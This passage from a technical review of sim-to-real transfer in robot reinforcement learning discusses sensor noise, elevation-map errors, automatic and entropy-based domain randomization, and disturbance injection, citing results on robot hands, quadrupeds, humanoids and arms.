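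The researchers also added noise, much of it constant within an episode. The block's measured position had one error, typically 5 mm, that stayed fixed throughout an episode and another, typically 1 mm, that changed at each step. The researchers then trained policies without some of these additions and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. The block's position came from tracked lights or from three ordinary cameras.

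| Training | Median successes in a row, tracked lights | Median successes in a row, ordinary cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 11.5 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| No dropouts, backlash, action delays or other added effects | 2 | Not reported |

Sensor noise in training mattered more with ordinary cameras, which is plausible because position estimates from those cameras were off by about 9 mm on real images. The drop from 13 to 2 shows that the added effects mattered as a group, but not how much the dropouts contributed. Andrychowicz and colleagues give sensible reasons for withholding the touch and joint sensors, but those reasons are untested because they report no policy that used these sensors.

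### Why DeXtreme included random poses

In Handa and colleagues' DeXtreme project, a neural network estimated the pose (position and orientation) of a cube in a four-fingered Allegro Hand. It used images from three cameras, with no lights to track. When the fingers hid too much of the cube, the estimate sometimes jumped. Such jumps are especially dangerous for a policy with memory, because one false pose can also affect its later decisions.

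The researchers therefore fed the policy completely random poses during training. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew a probability $p$ between 0 and 0.3. At each step, the policy then received

$$o_t = (1 - m_t)\,x_t + m_t\,x_{\text{random}},$$

where $x_t$ is the pose it would otherwise have received and $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A policy trained this way has a reason to ignore a sudden jump and rely on earlier readings.

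However, each step's pose was replaced with a random one independently of the step before. Even with $p = 0.3$, the probability of ten random poses in a row, which would last a third of a second, is only about six in a million. A real finger can block the view for much longer. Other training settings made the policy receive old poses again, which better imitates a frozen estimate, but wrong estimates that persist remained rare.

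The best policies also caused some of these errors. They tended to cage the cube with the fingers, which hid its lettered faces from all three cameras and made the estimated pose unreliable. In simulation, random poses appeared equally often however the fingers moved, so they gave the policies no incentive to keep the cube visible. The policies coped with the errors and still performed better overall than those that caged the cube less. Handa and colleagues offer this as an informal observation and don't compare policies trained with and without random poses.

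### When fewer readings work better

Even accurate readings can make transfer harder. Tan and colleagues trained some of Minitaur's trotting controllers with four inputs: the body's forward and sideways tilt and how fast each was changing. Others also received the eight motor angles, for twelve inputs in total. The twelve-input controllers scored higher in simulation but lower on the real robot, both with and without randomization, though each group had only nine real runs.

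Tan and colleagues suggest that with more inputs, the robot is less likely to encounter combinations of readings that it saw in training. As a rough example, dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 10,000 combinations for four inputs and a trillion for twelve. Seven million training steps could cover all 10,000 combinations hundreds of times, but would reach less than 0.001% of the trillion. A gait uses only a small part of either set, but if the real motors lag differently from the simulated ones, the same motor angles will occur with different tilts. The combination of readings could then be new even if every sensor is accurate. This explanation is plausible, but Tan and colleagues did not measure how far the real readings differed from those in training.

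Xie and colleagues' Laikago robot could pace, a gait in which both legs on one side swing together, when its policy received an estimate of the body's velocity. Without the estimate, the real robot often fell sideways. Randomizing masses, motor stiffness and latency did not prevent the falls, and neither did sideways pushes during training. The paper does not give the number of falls.

These results are compatible because the two tasks needed different information. A pacing robot has to place its feet according to its sideways speed. In a simple model of balance, a robot with its center of mass at height $h$ and a sideways speed $v$ can stop by stepping to a point

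$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

to the side of its center of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For $h = 0.4$ m, this is about 10 cm at 0.5 m/s and zero at rest. The body's tilt could be the same in both cases, and Xie's policy had no memory with which to infer the speed from earlier readings.

Minitaur's legs swing only forward and backward. For the trot, Tan and colleagues supplied a fixed pattern of leg movements, which the policy could adjust by at most 0.25 radians, mainly to keep the robot balanced, so the policy had little need for the motor angles. Another Minitaur policy learned to gallop without such a pattern. It used all twelve inputs, including the motor angles, and still worked on the real robot.

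The consequences of an error matter too. Laikago's biased velocity estimate caused a slow drift that an operator could correct, while leaving the estimate out caused falls. Tan and colleagues did leave out the direction Minitaur was facing, because that measurement drifted quickly and the robot could run without it.

### A metal floor that looked like a trench

Walking robots increasingly use depth cameras or laser scanners (LiDAR) to see the ground before they step on it. Software often combines the measurements into an elevation map, a grid that holds one height for each patch of ground. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how such maps went wrong while the four-legged ANYmal walked through forests, snow and underground sites.

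| Surroundings | Problem in the map |
|---|---|
| Reflective metal floor | A trench that did not exist |
| Snow, seen by stereo cameras | No heights at all |
| Overhanging branches | Tall obstacles |
| Soft plants or deep snow | A surface that could not support a foot |
| Slippery or yielding ground | Heights in the wrong places, because the robot had misjudged its own movement |

Miki and colleagues trained with more structured errors because small independent errors in each height would not have produced a trench or shifted a whole patch of ground. Some errors changed at every point, others moved all the heights around one foot together, and others stayed constant for an episode. The map was fairly good in 60% of episodes, had large offsets in 30%, and was made useless by strong noise in 10%. The simulator also raised or lowered whole sections of terrain in the map, as vegetation or deep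 snow might.

The policy's network learned how much to rely on the map, based on what the robot sensed through its legs. When ANYmal stepped on a foam block that looked solid, the policy lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the correction after the foot left the foam. The robot did not fall in any of the deployments, which included a 2.2 km mountain hike. This is strong evidence for the complete system, but it doesn't show how much the structured errors contributed. Miki and colleagues also warn that the policy acts as if the ground continues where the map has no information, so the robot might step off a narrow cliff or a stepping stone.

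*DAWN* (2026) reports that vision-based walking methods commonly train on clean depth images and rely on hand-tuned filters on the robot to handle noise. In *DPL* (2025), a humanoid stumbled in eight of ten trials when researchers skipped a final stage of training that adjusted its vision and movement together. The researchers mainly blamed delays and position errors in the real depth measurements.

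*Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion* (2026) compared three methods on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a LiDAR. The robot completed all 45 trials on stairs, gaps and obstacles but failed four of 15 on stepping stones. When a laser beam hits the edge of a stone, part of its light returns from the stone and part from the ground behind it, and the scanner can report a distance in between. These false points made separate stones look connected. The robot failed only on the terrain where this error would matter most, which supports the explanation that false points caused the failures, although stepping stones are also difficult for other reasons.

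An elevation map can also be accurate and still omit a hazard. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, placed a box, a bottle, a phone and a water spill in front of a humanoid's LiDAR. The box was clear in the map, the bottle was hard to tell from noise, and the phone and the water did not show up. Adding noise to the map's heights in training can't teach a policy to avoid water, because the map is the same whether or not water is there.

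### Errors caused by the robot's own movement

A walking robot's footsteps shake its sensors. *StairMaster* (2026) trained a four-legged robot to climb stairs with open backs, and simulated the camera's jolts by shifting the depth images. It also added errors along the edges of steps, where real depth cameras often fail.

Movement also affects elevation maps. A robot can't see the ground under its feet, so it relies on heights measured earlier and uses an estimate of its own movement to work out where they are now. *UniPoint* (2026) reports that fast movements and vibration made this estimate drift on a real humanoid using a conventional elevation map. The resulting errors at edges were only centimeters, but the paper calls them fatal on gaps, stepping stones and balance beams.

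The drift can be large. *Enhancing Graph-Based SLAM in GNSS-Denied environments by leveraging leg odometry* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose mapping software recorded a climb of more than 30 m on a 400 m path with less than 5 m of real relief. If the error grew evenly, the robot would misjudge its height by about 6 cm for every meter it walked, so ground mapped a meter earlier would seem too low by a large part of a stair's height. The mapping software failed here, not a trained policy, but a policy that used the map would receive the same error.

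One remedy is to measure the ground closer to where the robot steps. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) compared an elevation map with small distance sensors on the feet. When the researchers increased the errors in the robot's estimated movement from zero to four times the usual training level, success fell by 51.7% with the map and by 24.3% with the foot sensors, which depend less on remembering where the ground was.

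### Walking without sight

When depth measurements become useless, a policy can ignore them and walk by feel. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree Go2 to do this. The simulator sometimes corrupted the depth images, and when it did, the policy learned to copy a teacher that walked without seeing the terrain. A separate part of the network learned to detect bad images and block them.

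In simulated tests with severe corruption on slopes, stairs and rough ground, policies whose teacher had never practiced without the terrain map failed every time. When the teacher had practiced without it, policies succeeded in 73 to 96% of attempts, depending on the terrain. Adding the detector raised this to 95 to 100%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what to do without vision.

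The real robot also kept walking when Wang and colleagues covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it or waved a mirror in front of it. With strong artificial motion blur on stairs, it succeeded in only three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1.0 m/s. Training had included blocked images, rectangular patches and random noise, but not this kind of blur. A blurred staircase may also look more like real terrain than a blank image does, which would make it harder to reject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corruptions they chose cannot cover every sensor fault.

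Detecting the fault is not always enough. In *CAP* (2026), a G1 completed 39 of 40 trials with a clear or partly covered camera. With the camera fully covered, it completed all five trials on stairs but failed all 15 on a raised platform, a gap and a course that combined obstacles (five each). On stairs, the policy can respond to a foot hitting a step by lifting it higher, but at a gap there is no sign of trouble until the foot has nothing to land on.

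## Do wider randomization ranges prevent these failures?

Engineers often respond to a failed transfer by widening the randomization ranges and retraining. This can work if the real robot was outside the range on a setting that affects the task. But wider ranges can make a policy slower or prevent it from learning at all, and they don't help if the failure has another cause.

### A robot that needed no randomization

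Xie and colleagues trained their four-legged Laikago to trot and pace with every physical setting in the simulator fixed. The policies worked on the real robot without further training. The researchers then loaded the robot with bricks and delayed its commands to find its limits, counting a test as passed if the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds. The trotting robot carried 10 kg and tolerated 16 ms of latency, close to the simulated limits of 9 kg and 17 ms. The pacing robot carried 8 kg, far less than its simulated limit of 20 kg.

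Feedback therefore made these policies quite tolerant of conditions they had never trained on. Laikago was also easy to simulate, because the manufacturer's figure for its body mass is typically within 5% of the true value and the robot's latency is usually below 4 ms.

An earlier project with the same model of robot had found that policies did not transfer directly, even with randomization. That project used much stiffer joint controllers and gave its policies no estimate of the body's velocity. Xie and colleagues tried each of these design choices with and without randomization. They varied mass by ±20%, inertia by ±50%, joint stiffness by ±20 N·m/rad, and latency from 0 to 20 ms. The limits below are averages for three simulated policies of each kind.

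| Policy | Added mass | Latency | Sideways push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, soft joints | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |
| Pace, with velocity estimate | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |

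Randomization made the two poorer designs much more tolerant of latency, but the real robot did not need that tolerance. On average, the two designs carried less weight and withstood weaker pushes than before, although some of these limits varied widely among the three policies.

Randomization did not fix either design. Varying the robot's mass does not let a pacing policy sense its sideways speed. The stiff joints failed when a foot touched the ground later than expected. The leg continued its planned motion and sometimes kicked backward in the air, whereas a soft joint would have yielded. Randomization varied the joint stiffness only from 140 to 180 N·m/rad, around a nominal value of 160, so it never came near the 40 that worked.

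With the good design, randomization lowered the trotting policy's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot.

Xie and colleagues then randomized latency alone, again up to 20 ms. The resulting policy tolerated 32 ms in simulation and on the real robot, 12 ms beyond its training range. Policies trained without randomization, at zero latency, tolerated about 17 ms. A policy can therefore work well beyond its training range, probably because training rewards it for moving well at the edge of the range, not just for staying upright, which leaves some margin.

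The hardware tests used only one policy for each gait, and the gaits were slow. Xie and colleagues expect larger gaps between simulation and hardware in running and jumping. Their results show that randomization can be unnecessary or insufficient, but not how often each happens.

### Letting the training program set the width

Choosing ranges manually takes repeated trials on the robot and gets harder as the number of settings grows. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves. The team used it at OpenAI to train a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

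ADR gives each setting $i$ a lower boundary $L_i$ and an upper boundary $H_i$. For the policy, both start at the value measured on the real robot, so at first there is no variation. Training then repeats these steps:

1. In some episodes, the program draws every setting from its current range and uses the results to train the policy.
2. In other episodes, it picks one setting, fixes it at its lower or upper boundary, and draws the rest as usual. It records how well the policy does.
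3. Once it has enough results for that boundary, it averages them to get $\bar p$ and compares the average with two thresholds. For an upper boundary, the rule is

$$H_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} H_i + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_{\text{high}},\\ H_i - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_{\text{low}},\\ H_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule for a lower boundary is the mirror image. The step size $\Delta$ sets how fast a range can grow. Akkaya and colleagues measured the total amount of randomization as

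$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\,(H_i - L_i),$$

where $d$ is the number of settings. Doubling the width of every range adds 0.69 to this number.

A policy trained this way learns the task in one simulated world before it has to cope with many. Akkaya and colleagues also hoped that the variety would teach a policy with memory to adapt while running on the real robot. The Rubik's cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months of training.

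Automatic domain randomization (ADR) uses no information about the real robot after the starting values are set. It widens a range wherever the policy still performs well in simulation, and the real robot's values may lie elsewhere. The ranges ADR produced in Handa and colleagues' DeXtreme project illustrate this.

| Setting | Starting range | Range after ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the cube | 0.3 to 0.9 times the default | 0.01 to 1.60 |
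| Friction of the hand | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Motor effort | 0.9 to 1.1 times the default | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Joint damping | 0.75 to 1.5 times the default | 0.43 to 1.6 |
| Fixed delay of commands | None | Up to 1.5 control steps (50 ms) |

The range for motor effort grew to include motors 2.5 times as strong as the default, but none weaker than 90% of the default. A hot or worn motor is more likely to be weak than strong. The paper does not explain why the lower boundary did not move. Weaker motors may have made the task too hard, or the researchers may have set a limit there.

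### ADR and hand-set ranges on a real hand

DeXtreme also provides some of the best evidence for wide ranges. On the real hand, the policy trained with ADR had daily averages of 20.8 to 27.8 consecutive successes, while a policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged between 10.0 and 14.8. The difference was small in simulation, where the ADR policy averaged about 38 and the other about 35, though the simulated conditions may not have been identical.

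Handa and colleagues list the result of every attempt, which makes it possible to see where the advantage came from.

| 30 real attempts with each policy | ADR | Hand-set ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average successes in a row | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| Median | 17 | 10 |
| Attempts with five successes or fewer | 6 | 6 |
| Attempts with more than 35 successes | 8 | 0 |

Early failures were equally common with both policies, but the ADR policy did better because its good runs lasted much longer. One reason may be that the other policy sometimes got the cube stuck in a position it could not recover from, a problem the ADR policies overcame.

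The two policies differed in more than the width of their ranges. The ADR policy trained for 60 hours and the hand-set policy for 34. ADR also introduced effects whose ranges started at zero, including the fixed command delay and disturbances generated by random neural networks. If the hand-set policy used the starting ranges, as the paper suggests, it never trained with these effects. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from new kinds of variation.

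Luck may have contributed too. Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with the same randomization but different random seeds performed quite differently on the real hand. Most of their trials also used a hand with a loose connection in its thumb. We can reasonably conclude that the whole ADR procedure helped, but not that doubling the width of a range would double the number of successes.

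Handa and colleagues compile OpenAI's earlier results with a block. Three policies trained with increasing amounts of automatic domain randomization (ADR) averaged 13.3, 16.0 and 32.0 successes on the real hand. The smallest amount took about 14 days of training and the larger ones took months, so the width of the ranges and the training time increased together. An older policy with hand-set ranges averaged 18.8 successes after 50 hours of training, more than two of the three ADR policies.

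### What a wide range costs

A policy that can't distinguish between the simulated worlds it trains in has to choose actions that are acceptable in all of them. Suppose a robot should accelerate as fast as it can without slipping. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, it can accelerate at up to $0.8 \times 9.8 \approx 7.8$ m/s². If training also includes floors with a coefficient of 0.3, the limit there is 2.9 m/s². A fall ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward, so the best policy on average may accelerate gently everywhere, even if the real floor has good grip. A policy with memory can lose less speed by identifying which floor it is on, but it still has to move cautiously until it has done so.

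Tan and colleagues tested controllers on the simulated Minitaur at ten values of each randomized setting, keeping the other settings at their defaults. Controllers trained with randomization had lower average returns than those trained without it, but their returns varied less. For example, a controller trained without randomization did best near the robot's default inertia and could do much worse when the inertia changed.

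Yet the randomized controllers transferred better to the real Minitaur. The simulated tests changed only one setting at a time, so the simulated robot stayed fairly close to the default. The real robot probably differed from the default in several ways at once, which would make the steadier controllers more useful.

A small randomization range can help. *GzDRL* (2026) reports a simulated experiment in which a quadrotor balanced a pendulum. Varying mass, inertia and motor response by 10% either way lowered average training reward from 428 to 398. In 1,000 test episodes with varied settings, however, the randomized policy scored 643, compared with 440 for the policy trained without randomization.

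Even a randomization range that includes the true values can be a poor substitute for knowing them. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum in place of a real robot. The pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the training simulator assumed 1.0 for both. Scores were negative, and higher was better.

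| Training | Average score on the target pendulum |
|---|---|
| Wrong values, no randomization | −771 |
| Both values drawn from 0.3 to 3.0, which includes the truth | −749 |
| Values estimated from 10 recorded runs, no randomization | −344 |

The researchers detected no improvement from using the wide range instead of the wrong values. Once they had some measurements, randomizing by 50% around the estimate lowered the score by about 165 to 200 points. They explain that a policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, but acknowledge that the widest ranges may have needed longer training.

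Measurement had an advantage in this experiment because only two values were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the target exactly. Randomization did help when the researchers made the target differ more from the assumed values and took no measurements. They don't extend their conclusion to robots with backlash, unmodeled friction or other effects that the simulator lacks.

### When a wide range prevents learning

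If the range is too wide from the start, a policy may never learn the task. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), Tiboni, Klink and colleagues trained a seven-joint arm to push a box to a target. They randomized 17 settings covering the box's mass and center of mass, the surface friction, and the damping and friction of the arm's joints. All ten policies trained on a fixed wide range failed to learn any useful behavior.

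The researchers' own method, DORAEMON, widens the distribution during training, as ADR does, but treats the width as something to maximize. If $\nu$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws its settings $\xi$, the method solves

$$\max_{\theta,\,\nu}\; \mathcal{H}(\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success} \mid \theta, \nu) \ge \alpha,$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and

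$$\mathcal{H}(\nu) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\,[\log \nu(\xi)]$$

is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. For independent settings drawn evenly from intervals, the entropy is the sum of the logarithms of the widths, which is the ADR measure without the averaging. The number $\alpha$ is the success rate that the policy must keep up while the distribution widens. Tiboni and colleagues set it to 0.5.

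After each batch of episodes, the method updates the policy and then looks for a slightly wider distribution. To predict the success rate there, it reuses the episodes it already has and gives more weight to those whose settings would become more common:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{\nu_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k.$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes, and $\sigma_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The method picks the widest nearby distribution for which $\hat P$ is at least $\alpha$. If the success rate has already fallen below $\alpha$, the method first moves to a nearby distribution where the policy does better. Each episode provides information about all the settings, whereas ADR uses a test episode to adjust only one boundary.

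The success condition matters because a wide range can include worlds where the task is impossible. Tiboni and colleagues describe a cart that must hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with a force of at most half the cart's weight, the cart will slide down any slope steeper than 30 degrees, since $\arcsin 0.5 = 30°$. When the slope varies from −90 to 90 degrees, the task is impossible in two-thirds of the simulated worlds. Training on them wastes time and can damage what the policy has learned.

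In the box-pushing task, an attempt succeeded if the box ended up within 3 cm of the target.

| Training | Success across the full simulated range | Success in 30 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 4 (13%) |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 0 |
| ADR | 30% | 8 (27%) |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 (60%) |

In simulation, a policy could learn to handle much of the full range on which the fixed-range policies failed, provided the training range grew gradually. Training directly on the wide range was worse than using no randomization. The comparison with ADR is less conclusive because Tiboni and colleagues attribute its lower score to widening the range slowly, so more training might have narrowed the difference.

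Both methods weight every setting equally when they measure width, so doubling the range of an unimportant setting scores as much as doubling the range of the one that causes the failure. Handa and colleagues add that ADR does not account for how the settings interact. The result can depend on the order in which the ranges grow, and a policy may become better at handling one setting but worse at handling another. Tiboni and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution near the real robot's values when engineers know something about them, though this makes the optimization harder.

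### Twenty settings, and one that isn't there

Suppose a simulator has 20 settings, and an engineer chooses each range so that it has a 95% chance of including the real value. If the errors are independent, the chance that the real robot is inside all 20 ranges is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The robot will probably be outside at least one range, even though each range looks safe by itself. (If the errors tend to occur together, the chance of being inside all of them is higher, up to 95%.)

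To raise the overall chance to 95%, the engineer needs a 99.74% chance for each setting, because $0.9974^{20} \approx 0.95$. If the engineer's errors follow a bell curve, every range must be about 1.54 times as wide. The space of possible combinations then grows by a factor of $1.54^{20}$, or more than 5,000. Unless training is much longer, the policy will get far less practice with robots that closely resemble the real one.

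Fortunately, a robot does not need to be inside every range. For small differences, the policy's expected reward at settings $\xi$ is approximately

$$J(\xi) \approx J(\xi_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{\partial J}{\partial \xi_i}\,(\xi_i - \xi_{0,i}),$$

where $\xi_0$ is a list of settings that the policy handles well. The derivative $\partial J/\partial \xi_i$ is the change in reward per unit change in setting $i$. If it is close to zero, the robot can be outside that range with little effect. If only three of the 20 settings matter, the chance that the robot is inside the ranges that count is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$.

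A real Laikago robot carried 10 kg while trotting, even though its policies had trained with each mass fixed at a single value, so any payload put it outside the training range. But which settings matter depends on the task. A motor's torque limit at high speed may not matter in a slow walk but be critical in a sprint.

A missing effect does not appear in this sum at all. Suppose a simulator models friction in a joint as

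$$\tau_{\text{friction}} = b\,\dot q,$$

where $\dot q$ is the joint's speed and $b$ is a randomized setting. A simulated joint at rest has $\dot q = 0$, so its friction is zero whether $b$ is 0.1 or 1,000. No range for $b$ can reproduce the static friction that makes real joints stick.

Choosing the width automatically does not change this. Akkaya and colleagues could randomize motor backlash because they had added a model of it to the simulator themselves.

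Wider ranges can still help by accident with an effect missing from the simulator, as in the earlier example of a gripper that learns to squeeze harder. But this works only if some randomized setting rewards the behavior that the missing effect requires.

### Choosing what to randomize

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that static friction caused this problem on a real walking robot. Randomizing the usual joint settings (inertia, damping, motor strength and controller gains) led to failures on the robot. The policy worked after the researchers added static friction to the randomized settings and greatly expanded its range. Earlier models had jittered so severely that the robot could barely stand.

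The width of the range therefore mattered, but only after the researchers had added the right setting. They suggest that the larger range also protects against mechanical wear. The improvement on hardware supports their diagnosis, although training with a wide range of friction may also have made the policy less likely to make the small, rapid corrections that cause jitter.

*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) tested the choice of which settings to randomize more systematically, but only in simulation. When the researchers stopped randomizing either the soil or the properties of the obstacles, success fell below 70%. Without camera randomization, it fell to about 80%. Policies trained with variation only in details such as the obstacle's starting position did much worse. This ranking makes sense because soil and obstacle properties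 directly affect the forces on the bucket, but it also depends on how much each property varied in the tests.

An engineer can also use measurements to decide how wide each range should be. Tan and colleagues kept Minitaur's mass within 20% of its default because they had taken a robot apart and weighed the pieces, but they varied inertia by 50% because they had only estimated it. In 2026 lecture notes, Lee similarly recommends measuring the important properties first, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. Lee also warns against implausible combinations. For example, if a simulator draws mass and inertia independently from Minitaur's ranges, it can produce a body 20% heavier than the default but with half the inertia. Real bodies of roughly the same shape rarely differ in that way, so practice on such a body is mostly wasted.

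*What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) lists combining measurement with selective randomization among five factors that helped a policy trained in simulation fly a small drone. Together, the five reduced tracking error by more than half compared with earlier learned controllers.

Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only when tests show it is needed, but a policy's score in its training simulator may not show this. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization or sensor noise survived 95% of simulated runs on one level of the course, compared with 91% and 94% for two randomized policies. On the real bicycle, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. The researchers had removed all the randomization and noise at once, so the comparison doesn't show which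 omissions caused these failures.

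## Can training with disturbances cover effects that nobody modeled?

Wider ranges don't help when the simulator has no setting for the effect that matters. Training with disturbances doesn't require a setting for each effect. Almost anything that changes how a robot moves, such as a sticky gear or a soft floor, acts on it like an extra force. If a policy learns to work under arbitrary forces, engineers may not need to know which effect the real robot will add. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of high friction, which a simulator can imitate with forces at the contact points that oppose the motion. They consider it infeasible to list every way a simulation might differ from the real world.

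Suppose a simulator calculates a robot's accelerations $\ddot q$ from $M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = \tau$. Here $M$ contains the simulated masses and inertias, $h$ collects gravity, contact and the other simulated forces, and $\tau$ is the commanded torque. The real robot then follows

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = \tau + \tau_{\text{res}}(t),$$

where the residual $\tau_{\text{res}}$ is again the extra torque that separates the simulator from the real robot. For a walking robot, it also includes forces on the body, which no motor drives directly. The residual may be large, and it may depend on the joint's speed or on commands sent earlier. Each method prepares a robot for only some residuals.

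| Method | Size of residual covered | Timing covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random forces in training | Up to a chosen maximum | Changes at every step, regardless of the motion |
| Random forces plus a random offset | Up to a chosen maximum | The same, plus a part that stays constant for an episode |
| Random neural networks in training | Up to a chosen maximum | Depends on the robot's state, by a rule that changes between episodes |
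| Learned adversary in training | Up to a chosen maximum | Whatever the adversary has found to be harmful |
| Small-gain design of the joint controller | Up to a fixed fraction of the commanded torque | Any |
| Disturbance observer on the robot | Up to the motor's spare torque | Slow changes only |

### Random forces on a Sawyer arm

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested the simplest of these methods, random force injection, on a real Sawyer arm with seven joints. At every step, the simulator applied new random forces, centered on zero, to the arm and any object it was handling. The researchers had to choose 7 to 13 force ranges, depending on the task, whereas ordinary dynamics randomization required ranges for 31 to 67 settings.

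The arm had three tasks. In reaching, it had to bring its tip to within 1 cm of a target. In pushing, it had to move a block to within 3 cm of a goal. In sliding, it had to tilt a plate so that an object slid to within 2.3 cm of a goal without falling off.

| Training | Reaching (21 real attempts) | Pushing (21) | Sliding (7) | Object fell off in sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 4 (19%) | 4 (19%) | 0 | 7 |
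| Randomized settings | 13 (62%) | 7 (33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 (86%) | 17 (81%) | 1 (14%) | 4 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 15 (71%) | 8 (38%) | 0 | 1 |

These policies had no memory, and policies with memory generally did worse. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days tuning the randomized settings and allowed themselves up to two further adjustments after seeing the results on the arm. They tuned the random forces within a few hours and made no such adjustments. They conclude that random forces were at least as effective as randomizing the full set of parameters, and much easier to use.

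The result is good evidence that randomizing a long list of settings isn't always necessary, but weaker evidence that random forces cover more of the reality gap than randomized settings do. In pushing, the policy trained on randomized settings succeeded in only 55% of simulated attempts under its own training conditions, while the policy trained with random forces succeeded in all of them. Much of the difference on the real arm may therefore come from how hard each policy was to train. The difference in reaching is small enough to be due to chance, and no method made sliding reliable.

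Random forces that change at every step also cancel out quickly. If a simulator draws a random torque between −1 and 1 N·m a hundred times a second, the average over a second is typically only about 0.06 N·m, whereas a sticky gear can resist with 1 N·m in the same direction the whole time. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that random forces help less directly, by pushing the simulated robot into more varied situations, which may include those the real robot gets into. Later versions of the method add a random offset that stays constant for an episode, which is closer to the gear's steady resistance.

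### Random networks

The resistance of a real gear varies with the joint's position and speed, and the force from a soft floor varies with how far the foot has sunk. To produce disturbances of this kind, Cha and colleagues used small neural networks that receive the state $s_t$ of the simulated robot:

$$\tau_{\text{res}}(t) = 50\ \text{N·m} \times \tanh\big(g_\phi(s_t)\big).$$

The program draws new random weights $\phi$ for the network $g_\phi$ in each episode and never trains them. $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, so no joint receives more than 50 N·m. The networks also push the robot's body with up to 80 N. Half the simulated robots received no disturbance, which the researchers found necessary for learning a proper gait. Apart from these networks, they randomized only the delay.

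The humanoid TOCABI crossed the gym mat with the policies trained this way but fell with those trained using ordinary randomization. With policies trained using random forces and offsets, it sometimes crossed the mat and sometimes fell or veered badly off course. In simulation, Cha and colleagues tested three policies of each kind at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s.

| Training | Speed in default conditions | Speed with springs added to the joints | One minute on soft, rough ground with altered feet |
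|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized settings | 0.42 m/s | 0.00 m/s | All three fell within 6 seconds |
| Random forces and offsets | 0.72 m/s | 0.06 m/s | Two fell, after 12 and 52 seconds |
| Random networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.36 m/s | None fell |

The last two rows make the better comparison, because both kinds of policy walked well in default conditions. The policies trained with random networks coped much better with springs and soft ground, which training had never included. This suggests that making disturbances depend on the robot's state helps.

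The springs still reduced these policies' speed by more than half. A spring with a stiffness of 250 N·m/rad exerts 50 N·m, the largest torque the networks could produce in training, when the joint is 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) from its starting angle. Hips and knees probably turn further than that in an ordinary stride, so the speed loss may simply be due to spring torques larger than any the networks produced in training.

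Training with random networks also prepared policies for changes in ordinary settings such as mass and friction. In another simulated test, which drew these settings from the ranges used for randomization, policies trained with random networks stayed up in 99.7% of runs, compared with 94.1% for policies trained on those ranges. With ranges 10% wider, the figures were 98.4% and 89.5%.

OpenAI's Rubik's cube team had used random networks in 2019, in what it called a random network adversary. Handa and colleagues adopted the method for DeXtreme. It alters the command that the robot receives:

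$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{network}}.$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the policy has full control. In DeXtreme, automatic domain randomization raised the upper limit of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.16. Handa and colleagues saved memory by using a single random network and switching off a different part of it for each simulated hand.

The OpenAI team also used random networks to push and twist the cube. It compared them with independent random disturbances and with adversaries trained to make the policy fail. Random networks gave the best transfer from one simulation to another, which the team attributed to their greater variety. Neither project reports how its real hand would have performed without the networks, so how much they contributed to the success on hardware is unknown.

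### Adversaries that learn

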